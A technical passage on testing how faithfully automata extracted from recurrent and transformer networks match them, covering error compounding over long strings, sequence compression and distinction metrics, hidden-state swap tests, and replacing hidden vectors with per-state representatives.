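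The proof requires zero error on every reachable vector, and there may be infinitely many. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that equivalence with a weighted automaton is undecidable for a general class of recurrent language models, so no procedure can decide it for every network in that class. In practice, a researcher has a sample and an error rate that is small but may not be zero.

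### A small error rate gives no such assurance

Suppose a network follows the machine's transitions, except that at each step its hidden vector has a 1% chance, independent of everything else, of landing among those of the wrong state. The transition fidelity is then 99% for both the parity machine and the last-symbol machine.

For parity, let $p_t$ be the probability that the network and the free-running machine are in the same state after $t$ steps. They are in the same state if they were before and no error occurred, or if they were not and an error put the network right by accident:

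$$p_t = 0.99\,p_{t-1} + 0.01\,(1 - p_{t-1}).$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $p_t - \tfrac12 = 0.98\,(p_{t-1} - \tfrac12)$. Since $p_0 = 1$, this gives $p_t = (1 + 0.98^t)/2$. The last-symbol machine's state depends only on the latest step, so the probability is 99% for strings of any length.

| Measure, over 100 steps | Parity machine | Last-symbol machine |
|---|---|---|
| Next-step transition fidelity | 99% | 99% |
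| Right state at the end | 57% | 99% |
| Average share of positions with the right state | 71% | 99% |
| Right state at every position | 37% | 37% |

The last row is $0.99^{100}$ for both machines, because a run is correct at every step only if no error occurs. In this model 57% is a poor score for parity, since random guessing would score 50%. The 57% includes the 20% of runs in which the network's errors cancelled out.

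The assumption of independence matters a lot. A trained network is deterministic, so its errors come from particular inputs and may be spread out or bunched together. At 99% next-step fidelity, a 100-step string has one error on average. If every string has exactly one error, no run is right throughout, and every parity run ends in the wrong state. If 1% of the strings are wrong at all 100 steps and the rest have no errors, 99% of runs are right throughout.

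Even if errors are not independent, the share of runs with at least one error is at most $n\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate averaged over all positions of strings of length $n$. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, this bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee that at least 99% of runs of length 100 are free of errors, the error rate must be 0.01% or less, measured on strings of the same length and kind.

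Next-step and multi-step measures can also rank models differently. *Continuous surrogates versus threshold Boolean networks for modeling Arabidopsis ISR gene regulation* (Ruz, 2026) compared models of the activity of eight plant genes. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicted activity levels one step ahead with less error than a small neural network. But when each model ran on its own predictions, the forest got 71% of the genes' on/off values right and the neural network 99%. This is only an illustration, because the data had just nine time points and Ruz refitted the models to the trajectory they then had to reproduce.

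### Permutation automata

Errors persist in the parity machine because it is a permutation automaton, meaning that every symbol permutes the states. If $q \neq q'$, then $\delta(q,x) \neq \delta(q',x)$ for every symbol $x$, so by induction, as before, two different states stay different whatever string follows. A network that enters the wrong state therefore can't return to the correct one without making another transition error.

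With only two states, a second slip always repairs the first. With more states it usually leads to a third state. If the machine has $k$ states and each error is equally likely to lead to any of the wrong ones, the probability of being in the right state after $t$ steps is

$$\frac1k + \Big(1 - \frac1k\Big)\Big(1 - \frac{k\varepsilon}{k-1}\Big)^t.$$

For $k = 120$, an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, this is 37%, so almost every run with an error ends in the wrong state.

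The last-symbol machine is at the other extreme, because each symbol sends both states to the same state. Many machines are in between. In the machine for strings without 000, a 1 takes "none", "one" and "two" to "none", so a confusion among these three lasts only until the next 1. But a network that wrongly enters "dead" never gets out. Among the Tomita languages, the usual benchmark, only 5 and 6 have permutation automata, because the other five minimal machines all contain a dead state that other states can enter. Small errors therefore matter fairly little on this benchmark.

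### Errors in trained networks

The 1% example treats each error as a sudden jump to another state. In a trained network, an error may begin as a small deviation in the hidden vector that changes no output at first. It can change later outputs if the steps in between don't shrink it.

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, show that affine recurrent networks cannot shrink deviations in the hidden vector along the directions between states. In an affine network, the next hidden vector for a given symbol is a matrix times the current vector, plus a constant. Many recent recurrent designs, including Mamba, are affine. Suppose such a network has one exact vector for each state and reads a string that brings every state back to itself, as 11 does for parity. Chung and colleagues prove that the string leaves the size of any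 such deviation unchanged. If the network's weights are slightly off, each return adds a new deviation, and the old ones remain. A network with a nonlinear step such as tanh can instead pull nearby vectors back towards the right one.

They trained tanh and affine networks on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested them at lengths up to 1,000. The tasks were parity, counting modulo 6, and tracking the order of three objects. The best tanh networks were still at least 90% accurate at length 1,000 on all three tasks. Most of the affine networks failed much earlier on the two harder tasks, counting and order tracking. Negative Mamba, an affine network, reached length 1,000 on parity but only 100 to 200 on the other two. One exception was a two-layer affine network with gates, which reached length 1,000 on the three-object task.

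The networks failed when the spread of the vectors within a state had grown to about the distance between the two closest states. The median ratio of spread to distance was 0.97 at the last length a network passed. This suggests that the error rate per step can stay near zero for many steps and then rise steeply. If so, next-step fidelity measured on short strings would greatly overestimate fidelity on long ones.

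Chung and colleagues also explain why parity is a weak test. An affine update can swap the vectors for Even and Odd by reflecting every vector through the midpoint between them. A deviation then changes sign each time the network reads a 1 but never grows, so the network can give correct answers for a very long time without correcting the deviation.

The result can depend on sequence length alone. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) compares two versions of a linear recurrent network, with and without a term that adds the input directly to the hidden vector. Networks with the term fitted sequences of length 32 but collapsed on longer ones, while networks without it followed the exact automaton up to length 512. Any fidelity measure that stops at length 32 would score the two versions about the same. In the narrowest networks, setting the extra term to zero after training restored exact performance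 for 18 of 20 random seeds, so those networks had already learned the right automaton.

Results on a much larger permutation automaton support the same conclusion. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) tests models that read a series of swaps of five objects and must report the current arrangement, of which there are 120. After 256 swaps, one model got the final arrangement right 97.3% of the time. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, accuracy after 512 swaps would be about 95%, but it was 55.7%, with large differences between training runs. Accuracy averaged over all intermediate arrangements was still 91.2%, because it includes the many positions before the first error. An ordinary transformer got the final arrangement right 0.85% of the time, no better than chance, but got 9.3% of all positions right. These models are transformer variants, and the scores compare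 them with the true task rather than with an extracted automaton, but the two scores would also differ for an RNN.

### Right labels and wrong states

Conversely, final outputs can agree even when the states are wrong. The simplest cause is an imbalanced test set. For example, the first Tomita language contains only strings of 1s, so a one-state machine that rejects everything agrees with a perfect network on all but one of the $2^n$ strings of length $n$. Reporting agreement separately for the strings the network accepts and those it rejects reveals the problem.

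A second cause is that the output carries too little information about the state. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained language models to track the order of a set of objects through a series of rearrangements, and scored both the exact order and its parity, which depends only on whether the number of swaps is even or odd. One of the two kinds of model that emerged still predicted parity reliably at sequence lengths where it got the exact order wrong. If parity had been the only output, these models would have seemed to track the order at those lengths.

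*Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports a transformer that predicted a permitted next symbol at best 98.3% of the time on one regular language. A linear classifier could not cleanly separate the automaton's states using the transformer's internal values. On two other languages, the accuracy was 100% and the states were separable.

### Sequence compression and distinction

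To catch such cases, a test needs continuations long enough to tell the states apart. Vafa and colleagues built two metrics on this idea for models that generate sequences. Both use what they call the Myhill–Nerode boundary between two states, which is the set of suffixes that are valid from the first state but not from the second, each ending at the first symbol that makes it invalid from the second. In the language without 000, the boundary between the states after 1 and after 10 consists of the single suffix 00.

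The sequence compression metric takes two prefixes that lead to the same state. The model should accept the same continuations after both, and it scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. In practice, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one prefix and checked whether the model also gave each symbol a probability above 0.01 after the other prefix.

The sequence distinction metric measures recall and precision on prefixes that lead to different states. Recall is the share of suffixes in the true boundary that the model accepts after the first prefix but not after the second. Precision is the share of suffixes in the model's own boundary that actually distinguish the states. The model that plays cumulative Connect-4 at random has a recall of 0, even though its next moves are nearly perfect.

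The taxi transformers differed in the routes on which the researchers trained them. All three did well on legal next turns, but the new metrics told them apart, as they did for two models that play the board game Othello:

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi: shortest paths with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
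| Taxi: random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello: championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello: random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random walks could tell different states apart but often failed to treat two routes to the same state alike. Its compression score was 50%, but rose to 100% when the test used only suffixes of length 1. Low scores also coincided with fragile behaviour. Replacing 1% of the turns with random legal ones cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the shortest-paths model, but left the random-walk model at 99%.

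Both metrics can be applied to an RNN and its extracted machine. The researcher uses the machine's states to choose pairs of prefixes, then checks whether the network treats their continuations as the machine does. A network that accepts or rejects strings needs no probability threshold. This comparison uses only inputs and outputs, so it does not test the state map. To test that too, the researcher can replace one hidden vector with another and then compare continuations.

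A compression score depends heavily on the length of the continuations, because a single failed symbol in any of the 30 continuations fails the whole pair. With continuations of 85 symbols, each pair undergoes 2,550 checks, and if each check failed independently once in 1,000 times, only 8% of pairs would pass. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the random-walk taxi model and found a similar effect. They could read the correct intersection from the model's internal values after both prefixes in all 146 pairs they examined, although 94 of those pairs failed the compression test. They then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and moved only the destination. As the median continuation grew from 17 to 85 moves, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

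Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the model has an accurate map of Manhattan but loses track of its position on long, unusual routes. They support this with decoding and interventions. Strengthening the internal signal for the correct position after every move raised the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691. Vafa and colleagues had concluded that the model was very far from recovering the street map. The two conclusions are about different things, since a model with a good map can still produce bad routes. Similarly, poor full-sequence fidelity for an RNN may mean that the extracted machine has the wrong states, or that the network has the right states but sometimes moves to the wrong one. In either case, the machine fails to predict the network's behaviour on those sequences.

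A model that performs badly can also get a high compression score. Early in the training of a smaller taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues measured a score of 0.404 when only 1.8% of its rides stayed on the street map. A model can produce the same wrong continuations after two prefixes, so the metric is informative only for a model that does reasonably well at the task.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the same idea inside the network, comparing which neurons are active after different prompts in transformers that write out intermediate steps. Prompts that lead to the same state should activate similar neurons, and those that lead to different states should not. The models did well, but overlap between active neurons is evidence that the state can be read from the activations, and does not show how the model would continue.

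Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that Vafa's metrics depend on an arbitrary probability threshold. They instead search for valid sequences after which a chess-playing transformer chooses an illegal next move. All 24 of their models made such errors, and how often a model failed depended heavily on the opponent. One model, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves the model rated most likely, 67% when the opponent played random legal moves, and 97% when the opponent always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply.

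## Swapping whole hidden states and comparing continuations

In a swap test, a researcher stops the network partway through one sequence, replaces its hidden vector with one from another sequence, and lets the network continue processing input. The state map assigns the inserted vector to a state, and the extracted machine, started from that state, predicts the network's later outputs.

### The procedure

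The test uses three strings: a donor prefix $u$, a recipient prefix $v$ and a suffix $w$.

1. Run the network on $u$ and store its hidden vector $h_u$.
2. Run the network on $v$, then replace its hidden vector $h_v$ with $h_u$.
3. Let the network read $w$, and record its output after every symbol.
4. Start the machine in state $\varphi(h_u)$, let it read $w$ too, and compare the outputs.

In a same-state swap, $h_u$ and $h_v$ map to the same state, so the swap should not change the outputs. In a different-state swap, they map to different states, and the outputs should change as the automaton predicts.

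For the language of strings without 000, the recipient prefix 1 leads to the state "none" and the donor prefix 100 leads to "two". If the suffix is 0, the machine accepts from "none" but rejects from "two", so the swap should turn an acceptance into a rejection. If the suffix is 1, both states lead to "none" and the machine predicts the same outputs with or without the swap, so a network that ignored the swap would also pass.

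For this reason, only swaps between two different states whose predicted continuations differ should count. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such pairs eligible, and counts a swap as successful only if every prediction in the continuation matches the donor's.

The two continuations have to differ in at least one position. In one experiment with 16-symbol continuations, 242 of 256 pairs were eligible. The predictions differed for all 242 pairs at the first symbol, for 143 at the fourth, and for only 35 at the sixteenth. The machines were random, and many of their transitions lead different states to the same state, so agreement at the sixteenth symbol is weak evidence that the swap still has an effect there. This problem does not arise in a permutation automaton such as the parity machine, because different states never merge.

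Same-state swaps have no eligible pairs in this sense, because the predicted continuations are always identical. If a programming error prevents the replacement, every same-state swap passes. The two success rates therefore need to be reported separately, and a high rate for same-state swaps means little unless the rate for different-state swaps is also high.

### A complete swap repeats the donor's run

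A swap looks like an experiment on the inside of the network. But if the hidden vector is the network's entire memory, the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs already determines the result. After the swap, reading $w$ takes the network to

$$\hat f(h_u, w) = \hat f(\hat f(h_0, u), w) = \hat f(h_0, uw).$$

If the researcher replaces the hidden state reached on $v$ with the one reached on $u$ and then feeds in $w$, the network reaches the same vector as it does on the string $uw$ with no intervention. The recipient prefix $v$ no longer affects the result, so the researcher could get the same outputs by running the network on $uw$ instead of swapping vectors.

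The condition for passing therefore becomes

$$g(\hat f(h_0, uw)) = \lambda(\hat\delta(\varphi(h_u), w)),$$

for $w$ and for each shorter string that $w$ begins with. This extends next-step output fidelity to several steps: the machine restarts once, at the end of $u$, and then runs freely through $w$. A same-state swap compares the network's outputs on $uw$ and $vw$, which is what the compression metric of Vafa and colleagues does, except that here the state map chooses the pairs. A different-state swap corresponds in the same way to their distinction metric.

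A complete swap is an input-output test of whether two histories are equivalent. It can show that the state map is wrong, because if the map puts two histories with different futures into one state, their continuations will differ for some suffix. But the test gives no evidence about how the network stores the state.

In the parity network described earlier, the hidden vector holds two copies of the state, $a$ and $c$, but the output rule uses only $c$. A state map that reads $a$ passes every test that swaps the whole hidden state, because the swap copies both $a$ and $c$ from the donor. To discover that the network never uses $a$, the researcher has to replace $a$ and leave $c$ in place. A swap adds evidence about the network's internals only when it leaves some of the recipient's memory in place and that memory could have led to a different result.

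Varying the recipient therefore also adds no information. Inserting one donor vector into 1,000 recipients, with the same suffix, produces the same result every time.

### When the hidden vector is the whole memory

The argument holds only if $h$ contains everything the network carries forward and $f$ is the same at every step. Both conditions are easy to break by accident.

If the researcher copies only the top layer's vector, the lower layers keep passing up information from the recipient's history.

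An LSTM's state has two parts, the cell values and the output vector. At each step, the network scales the old cell values and adds to them, by amounts that depend partly on the output vector. If the researcher copies only the output vector, the output right after the swap follows the donor, because the output rule reads only that vector. At the next symbol, the network combines the donor's output vector with the recipient's cell values, a mixture that may not correspond to any input history. Grant and colleagues join the two parts before they intervene on an LSTM. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) does the same, so its LSTM with 128 units has a state of 256 numbers.

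A different problem arises when the network receives the step number as an extra input. Suppose the donor prefix has three symbols and the recipient prefix has seven. After the swap, the network reads the first symbol of $w$ at step 8, but in a run on $uw$ it would read it at step 4. Choosing prefixes of equal length avoids this. Some networks also look back at stored hidden vectors through attention or write to an external stack, and that storage is part of the memory too.

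One simple check covers all of these. The researcher performs the swap, separately runs the network on $uw$, and compares the outputs, which must be identical apart from rounding. If they differ, the swap left out some of the memory, the network depends on position, or a random element such as dropout (switching off units at random during training) is still active.

### Choosing the suffix

A complete swap can only reveal differences that show up in outputs, so its usefulness depends on the suffix. For example, a machine that accepts a string when the number of 1s is divisible by 4 has states 0, 1, 2 and 3, with 0 accepting. Reading a 1 moves it to the next state, or from 3 back to 0, and reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged.

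| Count so far | followed by nothing | followed by 0 | followed by 1 | followed by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 2 | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| 3 | reject | reject | accept | reject |

Suppose a network performs this task perfectly, but the extraction merges counts 1 and 2 into one state. The rows for these counts differ only in the last column, so every same-state swap between them passes if the suffix has at most one symbol. With the suffix 11, the swap fails. If the donor prefix is 11 and the recipient prefix is 1, the network accepts after the swap but would have rejected without the swap.

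The merged machine still needs a transition from the merged state on a 1. If the extraction picks the transition to state 3, the machine accepts when the number of 1s is divisible by 3. Its next-step output fidelity is still 100%, because the map restarts the machine before every symbol. In a free run on long random strings, it agrees with the network only about 58% of the time.

Scoring against the machine's prediction also requires swaps in both directions. From the merged state, this machine accepts after 11. The network also accepts when the donor is 11, but it rejects when the donor is 1, contradicting the prediction. Whenever two histories in the same state lead to different outputs, the machine can predict at most one of them correctly.

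*On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (Bassino, David and Nicaud, 2009) states the standard bound on how long suffixes need to be. In an automaton with $n$ states, if some suffix distinguishes two states, then one of length at most $n-2$ does. The bound follows from grouping together the states that no suffix of length up to $i$ distinguishes. At $i = 0$ there are two groups, accepting and rejecting, unless all states are of one kind, in which case no suffix distinguishes any of them. Raising $i$ by one either splits a group or changes nothing, and once it changes nothing, raising it further won't either. There can be at most $n$ groups, so at most $n-2$ rounds of splitting can occur.

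For the four-state counter the bound is 2, and the suffix 11 reaches it. *Minimization of Automata* (2010) calls automata that reach the bound "slow", because each round splits only one group into two. Every counter that accepts multiples of $k$ is slow, because telling count 1 from count 2 takes a suffix of $k-2$ ones. Most automata need far fewer rounds, and Bassino and colleagues prove that the average for random automata grows only like $\log n$. For a Mealy machine the bound is $n-1$, because it produces output only after reading a symbol.

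The $n$ in the bound must be the number of states needed to describe the network's behaviour, and the extracted machine may have fewer. The merged machine in the example has three states, so its own bound is 1, and a researcher who relied on it would test only suffixes that miss the error. It is safer to choose a number of states, $m$, up to which the test should detect errors. Suffixes up to length $m-2$ are then long enough for same-state swaps. To compare the network with an $n$-state machine, the same argument applied to the two machines together gives a bound of $m+n-2$. Nobody knows the right $m$ in advance, and a network that has not fully learned its task may not behave like any finite machine.

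Testing every suffix up to the bound soon takes too much computation. A machine with 20 states and two symbols has 524,287 such suffixes, including the empty one. Building the suffixes backwards takes less work. If a symbol takes two states to a pair that the suffix $s$ distinguishes, then that symbol followed by $s$ distinguishes the original two. In the counter, the suffix 1 distinguishes 3 from 2. Since a 1 takes counts 2 and 1 to 3 and 2, the suffix 11 distinguishes 2 from 1. At most $n-1$ suffixes are enough to distinguish all pairs of states in an $n$-state machine, because each useful suffix splits at least one group of states. L\* stores such suffixes as the columns of its table.

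These suffixes distinguish the states of the extracted machine, so they suit different-state swaps. They can fail to separate two states that the extraction merged, so same-state swaps should also use longer and more varied suffixes. Random suffixes work well for the counter, since about 99% of those of length 10 contain at least two 1s. They work less well when a difference can disappear before it affects an output. In the language without 000, only a quarter of random suffixes begin with the 00 that separates the histories 1 and 10, however long the suffixes are.

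### Swaps that leave memory in place

Replacing one vector in a transformer is only a partial swap, because the model can still attend to earlier positions. Grant and colleagues use this to test whether a transformer keeps a running state. They replace the whole vector at the latest position with one from another sequence. If the model then continues the donor's sequence, the vector carried all the relevant information, but if it continues the recipient's, the model must have obtained that information elsewhere. They conclude that shallow transformers on their counting tasks recompute the count from earlier input at every step. In a GRU, the same replacement would make the network continue the donor's sequence regardless of what it had learned.

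The experiment by Zhou and colleagues falls between the two cases. They trained looped transformers, which apply one block of layers repeatedly, to run Mealy machines with 4, 6 or 8 states. Each input contained a start state, a machine's full transition table and up to 32 symbols for the machine to read. At each symbol, the model had to predict the machine's next state and its output. Because the input specified the machine, the researchers did not have to extract one or fit a state map.

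The models computed the answers in sequence order, with the answer at position $k$ first becoming correct after $k$ loops (passes through the block). This resembles an RNN reading one symbol per step, but these models keep a separate vector of 128 numbers for each position and update every vector in every loop.

The researchers paired inputs that had the same table and the same symbols from position 9 on, but whose first eight symbols led to different states. After loop 8, they copied the donor's vector at position 8 into the recipient's run and changed nothing else. They excluded 19 of the 256 pairs because the first shared symbol led both states to the same next state with the same output. They read the predictions at each later position $k$ after loop $k$. In each of ten models, all 237 remaining swaps made the predicted state and output match the donor's continuation at all 24 later positions.

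The results depend heavily on when the researchers read the outputs. These models had learned to answer correctly only at the last position of each sequence, and they soon lost their earlier answers. When the researchers read all positions after loop 32, seven models had no fully correct eligible continuations, and the other three had one each. Even without a swap, average accuracy over those positions was only 38.1%. An RNN produces each output right after reading the symbol, so researchers don't have to choose when to read it.

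Much of the recipient's memory survived the swap. The vectors at positions 1 to 7 still came from the recipient's history, and later positions could read them through attention. The vectors at positions 9 to 32 had already gone through eight loops of the recipient's run. The model also adds the input symbols again before every loop, so even copying the vectors at every position would have left the recipient's first eight symbols available. Any of this could have led the model to produce the recipient's continuation, but it didn't. Success would be guaranteed in an RNN but was not guaranteed here, so it is evidence that the later computation takes the state from the vector at position 8.

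It is not evidence that the vector contains only the state. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues made same-state swaps at position 16, including in six models that had learned to answer correctly at every position. The swaps lowered these models' average accuracy at the next position from 100% to 95.2%. In a complete RNN swap, a drop like this would only mean that the network made mistakes on the donor's own string. Here the donor's vector may not have been compatible with the rest of the memory.

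A partial swap can also fail because it comes too late. In the same six models, a different-state swap after loop 16 produced the donor's answer at position 17 in 94.6% of eligible cases. Inserting the same donor vector after loop 20 lowered the rate to 0%, because position 17 already held the recipient's answer. Also resetting position 17 to its own vector from loop 16 brought the rate back to 94.6%, while the reset alone gave 26.2%.

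Other models undo a swap. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped transformers to combine a series of rearrangements of objects, then copied the vectors of several positions from one run (the donor) into another (the recipient). One model kept between 97% and 100% of the donor's answers, while another kept 2% and went back to the recipient's answers at 99% of positions. The second model had learned to repair stored values that did not fit its input. A failed swap here does not show that the vectors lack the state, since the rest of the memory can restore the old values.

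Sometimes the state is readable in places where a swap has no effect. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a small transformer that computes six internal vectors before it answers. In a two-step arithmetic task, they could read the intermediate result from all six. They then inserted vectors from a prompt with the same last number but a different intermediate result. This changed the answer mainly at the marker just before the six vectors and at the first two of them. The effect rapidly disappeared at the later vectors, even though the copied value was still readable there.

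All these models are transformers, but the lesson applies to incomplete swaps in RNNs. A swap can be incomplete by accident, as when a researcher forgets the cell values, or by design, as when the researcher swaps only a subspace of the hidden vector. Only an incomplete swap can show which part of the memory the network uses. But if it fails, the result is ambiguous, because the remaining memory may have overridden the part that changed.

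### Freezing a state when its answer appears

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a vector needs further updates once the correct answer can be read from it. They stored the vector at each position $k$ after loop $k$ and wrote it back after every later loop in the same run. They measured how often the model then correctly predicted both the state and the output at the last of 32 positions.

They ran this test on several groups of models, including two that had learned to retain the answer at the last position for many more loops than were used in training. One of these two groups was trained on a single random position per example, and the other was trained on only the last position with a varying number of loops. The table gives the average over three models in each group.

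| Group | no freezing | frozen at once | one loop later | two loops later | four loops later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | 100% | 4.1% | 80.2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Last position, varying loops | 99.9% | 6.3% | 20.2% | 87.2% | 99.8% |

The answers were available on time, but the vectors were not yet ready for later positions to use. When the researchers saved each prediction outside the model and left the vectors alone, the saved predictions for the last position were correct in 100% and 99.9% of cases. Position 3 was the first to fail. When the model computed it, the only difference from a normal run was that position 1 had missed one update. In models trained like those in the swap experiment, this lowered accuracy at position 3 to 68%, and the errors then built up along the sequence.

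This result is consistent with the 237 successful swaps, which also used a vector from the loop where its answer first appeared. After a swap, the model kept updating position 8, whereas freezing stopped every later update. The vector at position 8 was enough to redirect the run as long as the model could keep updating it.

The experiment does not show what the later updates add. The models have no position signal, so the changing vectors may also carry information about symbol order to later positions, which freezing would disrupt too. The researchers found the same pattern in a single recurrent network that another group had trained to solve mazes. It solved all 32 test mazes normally, none when they froze each pixel as soon as its answer stopped changing, 28 when they waited two more iterations, and all 32 when they waited four.

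Freezing has no direct counterpart in an RNN that reads a sequence, because the network computes $h_{t+1}$ from $h_t$ and makes no later updates to $h_t$ that could be blocked. But a vector that gives the right output, and that the state map assigns to the right state, can still lead to wrong outputs later. A swap test should therefore score the outputs after the next symbols as well as the output at the moment of the swap.

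## Replacing hidden vectors with one representative per state

A same-state swap replaces one real hidden vector with another. A researcher can also choose a single vector $r_q$ for each state $q$, called a state representative, and use it in place of every hidden vector that maps to $q$. This tests the claim that differences between vectors in the same state do not matter. For example, two vectors for the state Even in a parity network may differ in dozens of coordinates because their input histories differ. If the claim is right, replacing both with the same vector removes no information the network needs.

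### One replacement, or one at every step

To test a single replacement, the researcher runs the network on a prefix $v$, looks up the state $q = \varphi(h_v)$, replaces $h_v$ with $r_q$, and continues the run on a suffix $w$. The outputs should match those of an unmodified run on $vw$. As with swaps, the researcher should also insert the representative of a different state and check that the outputs change as the machine predicts.

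If $r_q$ is a hidden vector recorded after some prefix $u$, replacing the current vector with it is a complete swap with a fixed donor, and the result equals that of an ordinary run on $uw$. If $r_q$ is an average, there may be no input string that produces it. When none does, ordinary runs don't determine the result, so the test can show something new about the network's update rule.

In the more demanding version, the researcher replaces the vector after every symbol. The run starts from $s_0 = r_{q_0}$ and continues with

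$$s_t = r_{\varphi(f(s_{t-1},\,x_t))}.$$

The network computes its next vector as usual, the state map assigns that vector to a state, and the state's representative overwrites it. Since $s_t$ can only be one of the representatives, the modified network is a finite machine. Its transitions and outputs are

$$\delta_r(q,x) = \varphi(f(r_q,x)), \qquad \lambda_r(q) = g(r_q).$$

For a machine with four states and two symbols, eight evaluations of $f$ fill in the whole transition table. If the modified network's transitions and outputs match those of the extracted machine, the two agree on strings of any length. The researcher still has to test on whole sequences whether the modified network agrees with the original one. When the tables match, this test is equivalent to measuring the extracted machine's full-sequence fidelity.

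If the tables don't match, the state-symbol pairs where they differ are the places to check. For example, the faulty cluster from the language without 000 mixed 200 vectors for "one" with 100 for "two". On a 0, the cluster returns to itself if its representative is a "one" vector but moves to "dead" if it is a "two" vector. A machine that changes with the choice of representative probably has a state that should be split.

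### Which vector should represent a state?

The representative is usually the mean of the state's hidden vectors, which k-means already supplies if each state has one cluster. Another option is the state's actual hidden vector nearest the mean. A third is to train a small network that compresses each hidden vector into a discrete code and rebuilds a vector from the code, and use the rebuilt vector.

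The main objection to using a state's mean vector is that the network may never produce it. Suppose a parity network stores one number, $h$, which starts at −1. Reading a 0 leaves $h$ unchanged, and reading a 1 changes it to $1-|h|$. The network accepts when $|h|$ is above one half, and it makes no mistakes. In the Even state, $h$ is −1 before the first 1 and 1 after any later even count. In the Odd state, $h$ is always 0. If a sample contains equal numbers of both Even vectors, their mean is 0, which is the Odd vector. Inserting this mean for Even flips every later answer, although all same-state swaps pass. Using either of the real Even vectors instead keeps every answer correct.

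Something similar can happen in trained networks. Van Rossem and Saxe found that vectors for short histories often stay separate from the rest of their state, like the −1 here. Tanh units also tend to end up near −1 or 1, which *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) relies on for robot control. If all the vectors in a state have nearly the same pattern of −1s and 1s, so does their mean, but if half of them differ in one unit, the mean is near 0 in that unit, a value such a network rarely produces.

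The best way to answer the objection is to repeat the test with real hidden vectors from the same state. If these pass and the mean fails, the problem is the mean, and the researcher can use a real vector instead or a separate representative for each cluster of vectors. If the real vectors fail too, the state probably contains histories with different futures. A mean can also pass when some real vectors fail. The average of 90 vectors that behave correctly and 10 that don't will often behave like the majority, so a passing mean does not show that the differences among the 100 vectors are harmless.

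It also helps to measure how far the mean is from vectors the network reaches. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports the average distance between a cluster's centre and its hidden vectors in recurrent networks that classify what a user wants. The clusters were compact, but this distance grew with the size of the hidden layer.

The distance between the mean and a typical hidden vector is expected to grow with the number of units. If $d$ coordinates vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, a vector is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the mean and $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ from another vector. For 100 units and $\sigma = 0.1$, these distances are 1.0 and 1.4, so the mean is closer to a typical vector than two typical vectors are to each other. It is more useful to compare the mean's distance to its nearest reached vector with the same distance for real vectors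 left out of the average. In the parity example, the mean is 1 away from the nearest Even vector, whereas a new Even vector would be at distance 0 because it would coincide with one already in the sample.

### When a replacement error dies out

A replacement moves the hidden vector a little, and the later steps may shrink or enlarge that difference. Suppose that for any two vectors $a$ and $b$ in the same state, and every symbol $x$,

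$$\|f(a,x)-f(b,x)\| \le c\,\|a-b\|.$$

Suppose a single replacement moves the vector by a distance $e$. As long as the modified and original runs stay in the same state as each other, the gap between them after $n$ more symbols is at most $c^n e$. With $c = 0.5$, the gap shrinks by a factor of at least 1,024 after ten symbols. With $c = 1$, it may never shrink, and with $c = 1.1$, it may be about 117 times as large after 50 symbols.

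When the researcher replaces the vector at every step, new errors keep arriving. Let $\rho$ be the largest distance by which any replacement moves a vector. Then the gap $e_t$ after $t$ symbols satisfies

$$e_t \le c\,e_{t-1} + \rho.$$

For $c < 1$ the gap therefore never exceeds $\rho/(1-c)$. If $\rho = 0.1$, this bound is 0.2 for $c = 0.5$ and 1.0 for $c = 0.9$. For $c = 1$ the bound grows by $\rho$ with every symbol. The outputs stay the same as long as the gap is too small to change the network's decision.

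A network that stores state cannot shrink every difference between hidden vectors, because vectors in different states must stay apart. Consider a parity network that moves from $h$ to $\tanh(3h)$ on a 0 and to $-\tanh(3h)$ on a 1, with positive numbers for Even and negative ones for Odd. Its vectors settle near 0.995 and −0.995. If a replacement changes 0.995 to 0.8, the error of 0.195 falls to 0.011 after one symbol and to less than 0.001 after two. But 0.01 and −0.01 become 0.96 and −0.96 after five 0s. The network shrinks errors near ±0.995 and amplifies them near 0, the boundary between the states, so a representative close to the boundary is risky even if it maps to the right state.

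The affine networks studied by Chung and colleagues do not correct such errors on strings that bring every state back to itself, so the effect of a single replacement can last indefinitely. However, replacing the hidden vector at every step also removes errors that the original network would have accumulated. The modified network may then solve the task on long strings where the original fails. In that case it is more accurate than the original but not faithful to it, as with an extracted machine that outperforms its network.

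Some practical evidence suggests that removing such differences can help. *Remember what you did?* (2026) describes a robot policy that replaces its memory vector with the nearest of a set of learned vectors before passing the result to the part that chooses actions. Giving that part the original vector instead made the robot generalise worse.

### Mean states in a small network

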